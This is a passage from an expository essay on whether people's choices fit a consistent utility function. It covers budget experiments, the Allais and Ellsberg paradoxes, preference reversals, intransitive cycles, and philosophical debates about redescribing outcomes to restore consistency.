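Suppose α is 1.5 and u is the number of tokens. A person with this function splits the tokens evenly until one account costs more than 1.5 times as much as the other, then puts everything into the cheaper one. So a single utility function can produce both habits, much as the defenders of hidden utility functions would expect. The real participant didn't follow this pattern exactly, and sometimes put everything into one account at intermediate prices too. The fitted function did not explain most of the even splits.

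Choi and colleagues gave 25 rounds of the same task to a broader group than Berkeley students, 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. *Who Is (More) Rational?*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014, reports an average consistency index of 0.881, against 0.659 for random choosers. About 45 per cent of the participants scored above 0.95, and 23 per cent had no violations at all. Older participants scored about 0.05 lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes about 0.03 lower than people on high ones. Among households with similar incomes and education, an increase of one standard deviation in the score of the person who managed the finances went with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, which suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory.

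People can score high on consistency while making poor choices. Someone who puts every token into the first account, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1, because the function U = tokens in the first account fits all their choices. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever the first was more expensive, this person could have had more money at the same odds by switching to the second. Twenty-nine of the Dutch participants put almost everything into one account in this way. To catch such choices, the economists added a mirror image of each participant's choices, with the accounts swapped, and ran the test on the combined set. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

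Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested expected utility itself in *Ever since Allais*. They gave 168 students 50 budgets each, with three equally likely accounts instead of two, and calculated three scores for each student. The first score measures how close the choices come to fitting some utility function that rises with more tokens. The second allows only functions that never favour a gamble over one that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. The third allows only expected utility.

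| Kind of utility function | Students who fit perfectly | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that rises with more tokens | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Any that also respects plainly better gambles | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

For 85 per cent of the students, the drop from perfect consistency to the second score was larger than the further drop to the third, which tests expected utility. Since the 1950s, theorists unhappy with expected utility have mostly blamed the independence axiom and kept the rest of the theory. Dembo and colleagues conclude that this approach would help very little for most of their students, because the bigger failures were in the parts the theorists kept.

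They also examined the violations. With three accounts, three or more choices can form a loop without any two of them contradicting each other directly. A student with circular preferences, like those of the woman with the ornaments, could produce such loops without ever choosing x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. But every student who broke GARP made at least two choices that directly contradicted each other, like Ruth's on Monday and Tuesday. Circular preferences therefore can't fully explain any of these students' violations. Either the students had no settled ranking of some options, or their rankings changed, or they made mistakes.

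Afriat favoured the view that inconsistent choices are mistakes. He described a shopper who "has a definite structure of wants" (quoted by Dembo and colleagues) but is not fully efficient at satisfying them. A score of 0.95 can be read this way, but it means only that, for some utility function, the person never passed up something better that was more than 5 per cent cheaper. Someone who followed a rough rule of thumb, with no such function in mind, could get the same score.

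### Allais and the attraction of certainty

The French economist Maurice Allais found the best-known violation of expected utility in the 1950s. As Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, describes the experiment, people made two choices. The first was between:

- A: 1 million for certain.
- B: a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

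The second was between:

- C: an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, and otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Most people chose A and D. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Taking 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

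0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever utilities the three prizes have. In each pair, both options include an 89 per cent chance of the same prize, which is 1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The pairs are otherwise identical, and independence implies that the shared prize shouldn't affect the choice.

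The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky repeated the experiment in 1979 with smaller sums. They asked 72 people to choose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Eighty-two per cent took the certain 2,400. When the choice was between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, 83 per cent took the chance of 2,500.

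A utility function can still represent these choices, because they concern four different gambles, which a person can consistently rank A, D, C, B. But the function can't value each gamble at the average of its prizes' utilities. A defender of hidden utility functions can therefore accept Allais's result and add something to the function, such as the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million.

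The effect is also smaller in other settings. Allais designed his gambles to make independence fail, and one of them offered certainty. In the *Ever since Allais* experiment, a computer drew the budgets at random, and failures of independence added little to the other inconsistencies. Dembo and colleagues cite a related analysis of the same data, in which standard versions of expected utility captured 85.1 per cent of the predictable variation in choices and rival models captured 85.2 per cent.

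### Ellsberg and unknown odds

Allais's participants knew the odds, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, described a case in which some of the odds are unknown. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are white or blue in an unknown mix. Would you rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red, or if it is blue? And would you rather win $100 if it is red or white, or if it is white or blue?

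Many people bet on red rather than blue in the first case, and on white or blue rather than red or white in the second. The bets they choose have known odds, of 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. But if they maximise expected utility, the first choice implies that they think red is more likely than blue. The second implies that they think blue is more likely than red, because both options in that case include white. No single set of probabilities fits both choices.

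Ellsberg's evidence was a thought experiment, but many later experiments have found the same pattern. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, looked for it in data from 154 people who divided a budget among three accounts. One account had a known one-in-three chance of paying, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in unknown proportions. Suppose someone buys more of the account with known odds than of the cheaper unknown one, and does the same when the two unknown accounts swap prices. Under expected utility, both choices make sense only if each unknown account has less than a one-in-three chance of paying, which is impossible because their chances add up to two-thirds. But GARP allows both purchases, because neither was affordable when the person made the other. As with Allais, a utility function can describe such a person's choices, but expected utility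 can't.

The unknown odds did not make people less consistent overall. Twenty of the 154 participants (13 per cent) had no violations, and the scores were very similar to those in the experiment with known odds. Participants varied a good deal in how they treated the unknown accounts. A model that gives special weight to the best and worst cases fitted better for 43 per cent of them, and a model with a single set of probabilities fitted better for 45 per cent. Only 29 per cent scored above 0.9 for expected utility, compared with 50 per cent when each participant was scored on whichever of the two models fitted them better. So different people may need different kinds of utility function.

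### Asking the same thing in two ways

A more complicated utility function can fit the choices Allais and Ellsberg described, but preference reversals are much harder to fit. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with roughly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet was a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot was a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People first chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

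Suppose Ruth chooses the safe bet but would sell it for $3.50, while she wants $6 for the long shot. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, her preferences run in a circle:

safe bet ≻ long shot ~ $6 ≻ $3.50 ~ safe bet.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments designed to discredit this finding. They paid people according to their choices and checked many other explanations, but the reversals were no rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

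Even so, the inconsistency may lie in how people set prices rather than in what they want. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money, which let them distinguish circular preferences from badly chosen prices. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences. About two-thirds came from people asking more for the long shot than their own choices implied it was worth to them. People seem to give more weight to the $16 prize when they name a price in dollars than when they choose. Someone who believes people have hidden utility functions could say that the choices show what people want and the prices are mistakes, but would then need a reason to trust the choices more.

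The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

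Each person saw only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual choosing inconsistently. But the shares differ by 50 percentage points, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have answered the two versions differently. A utility function over numbers of lives can't produce this difference, because the numbers are the same in both versions.

### Tversky's cycles

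Tversky also tried to produce circular preferences directly. In an experiment from 1969, which Nurmi describes, he used five gambles:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 7 in 24 |
| 2 | $4.75 | 8 in 24 |
| 3 | $4.50 | 9 in 24 |
| 4 | $4.25 | 10 in 24 |
| 5 | $4.00 | 11 in 24 |

Each gamble offers a slightly smaller prize than the one above it and a slightly better chance of winning. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so the difference between neighbours was hard to see. A sizeable group of participants chose by the prize when they compared neighbours, preferring 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. When they compared 1 with 5, the difference in the chances was obvious, and they preferred 5. The woman with the ornaments ended up with circular preferences in much the same way, by ignoring differences too small to notice.

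Tversky gave a preliminary test to 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to produce cycles, so the experiment does not show that such cycles are common. But a few slips could not easily have produced a cycle in these students' usual answers, because he asked them about every pair 20 times.

### Errors and changing moods

People often give different answers when they face the same choice again. Choi and colleagues list several reasons why someone with sensible preferences might violate GARP. The person may miscalculate, click in the wrong place, or use a simple rule because working out the best choice is too much trouble. Something the experimenter can't see, such as the outcome the person is hoping for, may also change between rounds. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) study another possibility, that some people prefer a mixture of two gambles to either one and so might switch between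 them on purpose.

Economists model this variation with random utility. In one version, the person has a fixed utility function and sometimes errs, but seldom makes costly errors. *Revealing Preferences Graphically* uses a standard formula for this, in which the probability of choosing an option x is

e^(γu(x)) divided by the sum of e^(γu(y)) over all the available options y.

If γ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as γ grows, they choose the best option more reliably. When γ is above zero and there are two options, they pick the better one more than half the time. Their most frequent choices therefore follow their utility function and can't form a cycle. If Tversky's cycles are real, errors of this kind don't explain them.

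In the other version, the utility function itself changes from one occasion to the next, which can produce cycles. Suppose Ruth has three equally common moods. In the first she ranks A above B above C, in the second B above C above A, and in the third C above A above B. Her ranking is transitive in every mood, but over many trials she will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and she will pick B over C and C over A just as often.

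In 2011 the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that researchers had been mistaking patterns like this for circular preferences. There is a way to check. No transitive ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A, so on any one occasion at most two of the three can hold. However Ruth's moods are mixed, the probabilities of the three choices must therefore satisfy

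P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Ruth's probabilities add up to exactly 2. If she made each of the three choices nine times in ten, the probabilities would add up to 2.7, and no mixture of transitive moods could explain them. Regenwetter and his colleagues used conditions like this one to re-examine Tversky's data, and they also reviewed more than 20 other studies that had reported cycles. Much of the evidence was compatible with transitive preferences that vary.

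This is a good reason to doubt that circular preferences are common, but it doesn't show that they are rare. Someone who had circular preferences but chose against them by mistake 35 per cent of the time would pick each option in the circle over the next 65 per cent of the time. Those probabilities add up to 1.95, so this person would pass the test.

The reply also makes it harder to say that a utility function captures Ruth's desires. It keeps her preferences transitive by giving her a different ranking in each mood. She then has a utility function whenever she makes a choice, but there may be no single function that she has all week. Different rankings in different moods could explain her purchases on Monday and Tuesday, as well as the head-on clashes in the budget experiments.

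Changing moods don't explain the other violations so easily. Suppose Ruth always maximises expected utility but her utilities vary from day to day. The argument from independence implies that on any day when she would choose A over B in Allais's experiment, she would also choose C over D. Over many days, or over many people like her, the safer option should be equally popular in both pairs. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, its share fell from 82 per cent in the first pair to 17 per cent in the second. Ordinary errors don't explain this drop either. If most people really prefer the safer option, and errors are equally likely in both directions and happen less than half the time, most people should still choose it in both pairs.

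The same reasoning applies to Ellsberg's urn, where a change in beliefs about white and blue would shift both bets together, and to the disease problem, where two large groups chosen at random should contain about the same mix of moods. In preference reversals, slips and moods should sometimes lead people to choose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet, but experimenters see this much less often than the opposite reversal.

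Choi and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which John Hey and Chris Orme asked people to make a very large number of choices between gambles. Participants departed from expected utility theory less often as they went on, and for almost 40 per cent of them the theory fitted as well as rival theories did. Some of what looks like a stable attitude to risk may be unfamiliarity with the task.

### How near people come, and where

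People are most consistent when they make many similar choices about money and can see the prices. In that setting, most students' choices fit some utility function to within 5 per cent of their budgets, and those of Dutch adults to within about 12 per cent on average. Expected utility fits less well. In the *Ever since Allais* experiment, only about one student in six came within 5 per cent of maximising it. When one option is certain or the odds are unknown, many people depart from expected utility in a predictable direction, though a more complicated function could still describe their choices. People are least consistent when they see the same options described in different words, or when they both choose between options and put a price on each. In those cases, half or more may reverse their preference, and no function of the outcomes alone will fit their answers.

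The high scores come from an easy test. Participants in the budget experiments divided tokens between accounts that differed only in price and chance of paying, and everyone presumably wanted more money. They didn't have to weigh cake against health, or a starving child against a rule about theft. Ruth could score 0.95 with tokens and still make a different choice about dessert every Friday.

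## Redescribing the options

Suppose Ruth eats cake one Friday and refuses it the next. Someone who believes she has a consistent utility function can reply that she faced different options. The first cake was at a colleague's birthday party, where refusing would have been rude, and the second was at a restaurant. Once the descriptions mention the party, the conflict disappears. This is called redescription, and it is the main way to show that an apparent contradiction is only complexity. In a case like Ruth's, the redescription may well be right, but unfortunately the same method can make any other pattern of choice look consistent.

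### Splitting an option in two

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome describes a traveller called Maurice. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly, whereas turning them down for Rome seems cultured to him. His preferences run in a circle, so no utility function over the three holidays matches them.

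Maurice doesn't seem irrational, though, and his explanation suggests a repair. The word "home" covers two things that he values differently, so we can give each its own number:

| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, without having refused mountaineering | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, having refused mountaineering | 1 |

Home is worth 4 to him when the alternative is Rome, so he stays, but only 1 when the alternative is mountaineering, so he climbs. Filipović points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) that such cases are easy to construct. They require only a consideration, like cowardice, that matters in some comparisons and not in others. Redescription makes that consideration part of the option's description.

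In a similar example from Sen, a guest at a party takes a pear from a tray of several pears and one apple, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. This breaks the rule about shorter menus, because removing one apple shouldn't make the guest switch to a pear. The guest switches because it is impolite to take the last fruit of its kind. If "an apple when there is another" and "the last apple" are different options, the guest can consistently rank the first above a pear and the second below it.

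Sometimes the menu matters only as evidence. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 game theory textbook. A diner offered steak or fish orders fish, then switches to steak when the waiter says there are also snails and frogs' legs. The diner believes that only good restaurants serve snails or cook steak well. Suppose a good steak has a utility of 1, fish 0.6 and a bad steak 0. If the news about the snails raises the chance of a good steak from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected utility of ordering steak also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, overtaking the fish's 0.6. The diner wanted a good steak all along, and we can describe that desire without mentioning the menu. The guest's desire can't be described without mentioning the tray, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is there.

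The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura instead count any option that good manners forbid as unavailable to the guest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that manners are only one consideration among many. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango but never the last pear. Redescription can handle this case because it lets a person weigh rudeness against their desire for the fruit.

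### A fair toss between two children

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that expected utility leaves no room for fairness, and in 1989 Mark Machina gave the problem a domestic form. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. The expected utility of the toss is

½u(Abigail gets it) + ½u(Benjamin gets it).

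She is indifferent between the two outcomes, so their utilities are equal, and a gamble between them can't have a higher expected utility than either one. Her preference for the gamble also violates independence, which implies that replacing one outcome of a gamble with an equally good one can't improve the gamble.

In Machina's story, Benjamin loses the coin toss and asks for another, arguing that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She would presumably tell him that he has had his chance. To her, Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. If we assign a utility of 1 to outcomes that follow a fair toss and 0 to those that don't, tossing the coin is worth 1 and giving Abigail the treat without a toss is worth 0. Once Abigail has won, giving her the treat is already worth 1, so the mother gains nothing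 by tossing again.

This redescription captures something many people care about. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and he thinks this explains well why lotteries are fair. If two children have equal claims to a treat that can't be divided, a lottery can give them equal chances of getting it instead of equal shares.

### Regret and disappointment

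In Allais's experiment, most people chose a certain million over a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but chose the riskier of two gambles when both would probably pay nothing. Regret might explain this. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing when that was likely anyway. Suppose the utilities are 1 for 5 million, 0.9 for 1 million, 0 for nothing and −1 for nothing with regret. The certain million then has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.891 for the first gamble, and the riskier of the other two gambles has 0.1, compared with 0.099 for the safer one. Expected utility therefore fits both choices if nothing with regret and nothing without it count as different outcomes.

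Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that this redescription is incomplete. If people regret getting nothing when they could have had 1 million, they should also regret getting 1 million when they could have had 5 million. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered balls settles each choice. In both of Allais's pairs, the riskier option pays 5 million instead of 1 million on ten balls, and nothing instead of 1 million on one ball. The two options in each pair pay the same on the other 89. Someone who compares what they got with what the other option would have paid on the same ball therefore faces the same possible regrets in both pairs. A theory of regret built on these comparisons satisfies the independence requirement, but it predicts that people will choose the riskier option in both pairs or the safer option in both, so it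 doesn't explain what most people do.

Disappointment accounts for Allais's choices better than regret does. A disappointed person compares a prize with what the same gamble might have paid. The risky option in the first pair pays 1.39 million on average, and the one in the second pair pays half a million, so getting nothing is more disappointing in the first. Baccelli and Mongin show that a standard theory of disappointment can reproduce the choices. But in that theory, how bad a prize is depends on the rest of the gamble, which the axiom rules out. They conclude that regret has the opposite problem, because it is compatible with the axiom but doesn't reproduce the choices.

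The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would instead keep the rule of averaging utilities and restrict the utility function. Disappointment would then be part of the outcome, and a further rule would determine how much it lowers the utility. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, discuss a book by Richard Bradley that largely endorses redescription. Schwarz reports that they regard his kind of approach as unworkable in practice for regret, and allows that they may be right. The dispute is partly about where in the theory to account for disappointment, but on either approach the explanation comes from a rule for when people are disappointed and how badly. Adding "with regret" to one zero and leaving the others unchanged does not provide such a rule.

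Baccelli and Mongin find redescription most successful with Ellsberg's unknown odds, where it changes the description of the uncertainty as well as the prizes. Take an urn with one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. There are two uncertainties, over what is in the urn and over which ball comes out. A bet on red has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the mix. A bet on black has a chance of two in three, one in three or zero. Suppose a person thinks each unknown ball is equally likely to be black or yellow, and values a chance of winning at its square root. Red is then worth 0.58. Black is worth

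¼√(2/3) + ½√(1/3) + ¼√0 ≈ 0.49.

By the same method, a bet on black or yellow is worth 0.82 and a bet on red or yellow 0.80. These values give the preferences Ellsberg described, so the theory implies those preferences rather than merely permitting them. But the person now maximises expected utility only over each uncertainty separately, not over the two together.

### Why it works on everything

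The regret defence of expected utility treats winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it as different outcomes. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under this defence "no longer is zero the same as zero" (quoted by Baccelli and Mongin). If theorists may split this outcome in two, it is hard to say why they may not split any option they like. If they may include the whole menu in the description of each option, every pattern of choice provably has a utility function.

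Take any person and any pattern of choices, however chaotic. For every menu S and every item x on it, replace x with the option "x from menu S", written (x, S). Then define

u(x, S) = 1 if the person picks x from S, and u(x, S) = 0 otherwise.

Each new option's description includes its menu, so the option appears on exactly one menu and gets only one number. On every menu, the options the person picks get 1 and the rest get 0, so the person always picks the options with the highest utility. The numbers also rank all the new options completely and transitively. The proof doesn't depend on what the person chose, so it holds for everyone.

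Versions of this argument appear in Bhattacharyya and colleagues and in Dietrich and List's *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016). Bhattacharyya and colleagues observe that the new descriptions make it logically impossible to break the consistency rules. For instance, the rule about shorter menus applies only when one menu contains everything on another, and under the new descriptions no two menus share an item. The method is the same as dating Ruth's cakes and giving 1 to the ones she ate, with menus in place of dates.

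Filipović shows how easily the method can be abused. Herb is buying shares and wants only a good return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of investing in Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. We can split Fiat into two options and assign a utility of 4 to Fiat when the alternative is Renault, 3 to Renault, 2 to Volkswagen and 1 to Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. This is Maurice's utility function with different labels. We can't use the axioms to distinguish the two men, so if Maurice is reasonable and Herb isn't, it must be for some other reason.

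Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a middle course between splitting nothing and splitting everything. They sort the menus on which an item appears into groups, and choosing the item from any menu in a group counts as the same act. For the polite guest, an apple needs only two groups of trays, those where it is the last apple and those where it isn't. The axioms then still rule out some patterns of choice, whereas they would rule out none if every tray formed its own group. For example, the guest would violate them by taking an apple from a tray of two apples and three pears, but a pear from a tray of three apples and three pears. Manners could not explain the switch, since neither tray has a last fruit of its kind.

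But the theory has no rule for sorting the trays into groups. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take the groups as given, and they acknowledge that this doesn't refute Sen's point that nobody can judge consistency without knowing the chooser's aims.

### Letting reason set the limit

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them could justify preferring one, and as the same outcome otherwise. Where no such difference exists, a person must be indifferent between them, which Broome calls a rational requirement of indifference. Maurice may therefore split "home" into two outcomes if cowardice makes staying at home worse. But if a Fiat share is equally good whether or not Volkswagen is on the list, Herb may not split "Fiat", and his preferences remain circular.

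This gives transitivity some content, but it relies on judgements of value. Many decision theorists hold a view named after David Hume, on which no preference is irrational by itself and reason forbids only inconsistent combinations of preferences. Broome argues that this view needs requirements to be indifferent between some options, because without them there are no inconsistent combinations to forbid.

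Deciding which differences count is also hard. Filipović, building on an objection by Bermúdez, changes Maurice's reason for not staying at home. Maurice now expects to spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down the real ones. Whether feeling silly justifies splitting "home" into two options depends on whether it makes the evening worse in a way that matters, which is close to asking whether Maurice can reasonably prefer not to feel it. If the feeling counts, we need a reason why Herb's hatred doesn't, but if the feeling doesn't count, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something he minds.

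Broome's principle can also justify a redescription that misstates the person's reasons. A guest might pass over the last apple only because the pears were nearer, but the principle would still allow us to describe the choice as polite, since politeness would have been a good reason for it. Baccelli and Mongin quote the philosopher James Dreier making this objection to any attempt to rationalise people's preferences by crediting them with reasons they don't have.

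Broome has a stronger argument than the Humeans about what rationality requires, because a rule that nobody can break isn't a requirement. But a description of what a person wants must include the desires that reason would reject. If Herb really does hate owning Fiat shares when he could have had Volkswagen, a utility function that ignores this makes his preferences look more sensible than they are.

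### What the person cares about, and choices nobody could face

Perhaps the person's own concerns should decide how finely the options are described. In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Mamou argues that decision theory has always assumed a description that captures everything relevant to the person. On that assumption, nobody may repair an inconsistent ranking by adding details afterwards, because every relevant detail is already there. Filipović replies that this excludes very little. Whether Volkswagen is on the list is highly relevant to Herb, so "Fiat when Volkswagen is on the list" and "Fiat when it isn't" were separate options from the start.

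Baccelli and Mongin discuss two principles of this kind. The first, drawn from Dreier, separates outcomes if and only if the person prefers one to the other. The second, drawn from the philosopher Philip Pettit, separates them if they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid. If one beach is warmer but more crowded than another, and Ruth cares about both differences but likes the beaches equally, only the second principle separates them. A utility function would still give both beaches the same number, and Baccelli and Mongin think that in practice a theorist using either principle would look for the same reasons.

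Dreier's version shows a drawback of describing options finely. Maurice's utility function puts "home, without having refused mountaineering" at 4 and mountaineering at 2, which implies that he prefers the first. But he could never choose between them, because if mountaineering is on offer and he stays at home, he has refused it. Nor could he choose between the two ways of staying at home, since only one of them is open to him on any occasion. Finer descriptions create more of these pairs. If every option includes its menu, options from different menus can never be alternatives, yet the function ranks all of them.

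Dreier turns this into a test. He calls rankings of such pairs non-practical preferences and thinks people can work them out by imagination. Maurice can ask himself whether he would rather be at home with no mountains to refuse or up a mountain. If he would rather be at home, his preferences are transitive. If he would rather be up the mountain even when staying home wouldn't be cowardly, he still prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, so splitting "home" hasn't removed the cycle.

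Filipović objects that Herb can pass the test too. Herb likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he may well like it better than Volkswagen, and his preferences would then be transitive without seeming any more rational. This is a serious objection if the aim is to define rationality, but it matters less if the aim is to find out whether Herb has a utility function. He does have one, though a strange one, if he sincerely ranks the impossible pairs in the required order.

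The impossible pairs make more sense in some cases than in others. Maurice's preference can be real without ever leading to a choice, just as a ticket-holder can prefer winning the lottery. He could be at home with no climbing trip to turn down, and he could be up a mountain, but he could never be offered a choice between the two. His preference could still indirectly affect what he does, for example if he asked his friends not to invite him climbing.

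The mother's case is worse because the axioms for gambles require her to rank every gamble on her outcomes, including the one in which Abigail is certain to get the treat after a fair toss with Benjamin. The function above assigns this gamble a utility of 1, the same as the toss itself. But a toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair, so there is no such situation for the mother to imagine. Savage's theory has the same problem, since it requires people to rank acts that yield impossible results, such as lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. Either the mother has no preference about the impossible gamble, in which case her preferences over the finer options are incomplete, or the theorist has made one up for her.

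Someone who defines preferences as patterns of choice can't appeal to imagined comparisons, because nobody could make the choices involved. So anyone who uses redescription to defend a hidden utility function has to treat preferences as states of mind and find evidence of them. Baccelli and Mongin separate two questions that need evidence, whether the person distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does and whether they rank them the same way. A polite guest can probably answer both. Someone who has just made Allais's choices may say they were afraid of regret, but this is far from confirming that they had two kinds of zero in mind.

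### Listing the reasons in advance

Dietrich and List try to limit redescription by describing options through their properties. In their theory, a person pays attention to a set of properties in each situation and has a fixed ranking of bundles of those properties. A property may belong to the option (being a big apple), to the situation (there being chocolate on the tray), or to the relation between them (not being the last apple).

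They illustrate this with a guest called Polite Pauline, who cares first about not taking the last fruit of its kind and then about size. She ranks the bundles in this order:

big and polite ≻ medium and polite ≻ small and polite ≻ big ≻ medium ≻ small.

From a tray with two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because she ranks a small fruit taken politely above a big one. Her ranking also predicts what she will take from trays she hasn't yet been offered. Given three medium pears and one big coconut, it predicts that she will take a pear, and if she took the coconut, the explanation would be wrong.

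Another guest, Weak-willed William, chooses as Pauline does unless there is a chocolate-covered fruit on the tray. The smell then makes him forget his manners, and he takes the biggest fruit. Dietrich and List give him the same ranking as Pauline and say that he stops considering politeness when he smells chocolate. This account is attractive for some inner conflicts because it allows a person to have stable priorities but lose sight of them. The same choices would result if William had two rankings, one polite and one greedy, and switched between them. Dietrich and List accept that several explanations can fit the same choices, and they suggest using simplicity, what people say and even physiological measurements to decide between them.

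How much the theory rules out depends on which properties it lists. Dietrich and List prove that if the list includes properties like "being this apple on this tray", then every pattern of choice has an explanation of the required form, by essentially the argument given above. So the list has to leave such properties out, and the reason is that they don't plausibly motivate anyone. Dietrich and List similarly limit changes in attention. They allow a person to care about different properties in two situations only if the situations themselves differ in some listed way, as William's do when chocolate appears.

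Schwarz raises the further difficulty that choices can't show which of two properties a person cares about if the two always come together. Suppose Ruth prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Her choices fit a preference for red cups just as well as a preference for coffee. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would settle the question here, but some properties always occur together in practice.

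### Finding a desire and making one up

Dietrich and List compare the problem to an episode in astronomy. Mercury didn't move quite as Newton's theory predicted, so the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it. But the same method had worked for Le Verrier in 1846, when he explained the irregular motion of Uranus by an unseen planet and astronomers found Neptune where he told them to look.

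A redescription likewise reveals an existing desire when there is evidence for that desire besides the choices it was introduced to reconcile. If Maurice minds being a coward, he should also be reluctant to back out of other frightening things, and might feel relieved when bad weather closes the mountains. If the guest is polite, they should also leave the last slice of cake, but take the last apple when eating alone. These predictions could be wrong, and each one that turns out right makes it more likely that the person had the desire all along. The desire doesn't have to be sensible. Herb's dislike of Fiat alongside Volkswagen would count if he complained about it and it showed in his other decisions.

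If the only evidence for a desire is that it removes the contradiction, the theorist has invented it. The same objection applies when the theorist uses a real desire only where it helps remove the contradiction, as in the Allais case, where people supposedly regret missing 1 million but never regret missing 5 million.

We can easily check whether Ruth ate the birthday cake to avoid being rude. If she did, she would also have eaten a birthday pudding she disliked, and she would have left the cake alone if her colleague had gone home. Her conflicting choices on two Fridays at the same restaurant are harder to check. She may have been hungrier on one of them, or more worried about her weight, and we can look for signs of that. If we find none, we could still remove the conflict by counting cake on different dates as different options, but we would learn nothing about what she wants.

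## The argument from one's own consistent behaviour

Some defenders of hidden utility functions think they can skip this detective work. Instead of looking for evidence of particular desires, they point to a consistent person they know well, namely themselves. If Ruth held this view, she might argue as follows:

1. I act consistently.
2. Whatever acts consistently follows some consistent system.
3. So at least one person's desires have a consistent formal description, even if it is far too long for anyone to write down.

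Ruth may have trouble with premise 1 on Fridays, but suppose she has stopped dithering and never catches herself in a contradiction. Premise 2 then sounds like a truism. Whether it is one depends on what "some consistent system" means, and it could mean any of these:

- a computer program that describes her behaviour
- a utility function that ranks what she did above everything she might have done instead
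- a utility function over the things she cares about, such as her weight, her dinner and the hungry child, that ranks what she did at least as high as the alternatives

Ruth can have both the program and the function that ranks her own behaviour highest, but so can everyone else, including people who contradict themselves daily. Only a function over the things she cares about would show that her conflicting desires fit together.

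### A program that describes behaviour

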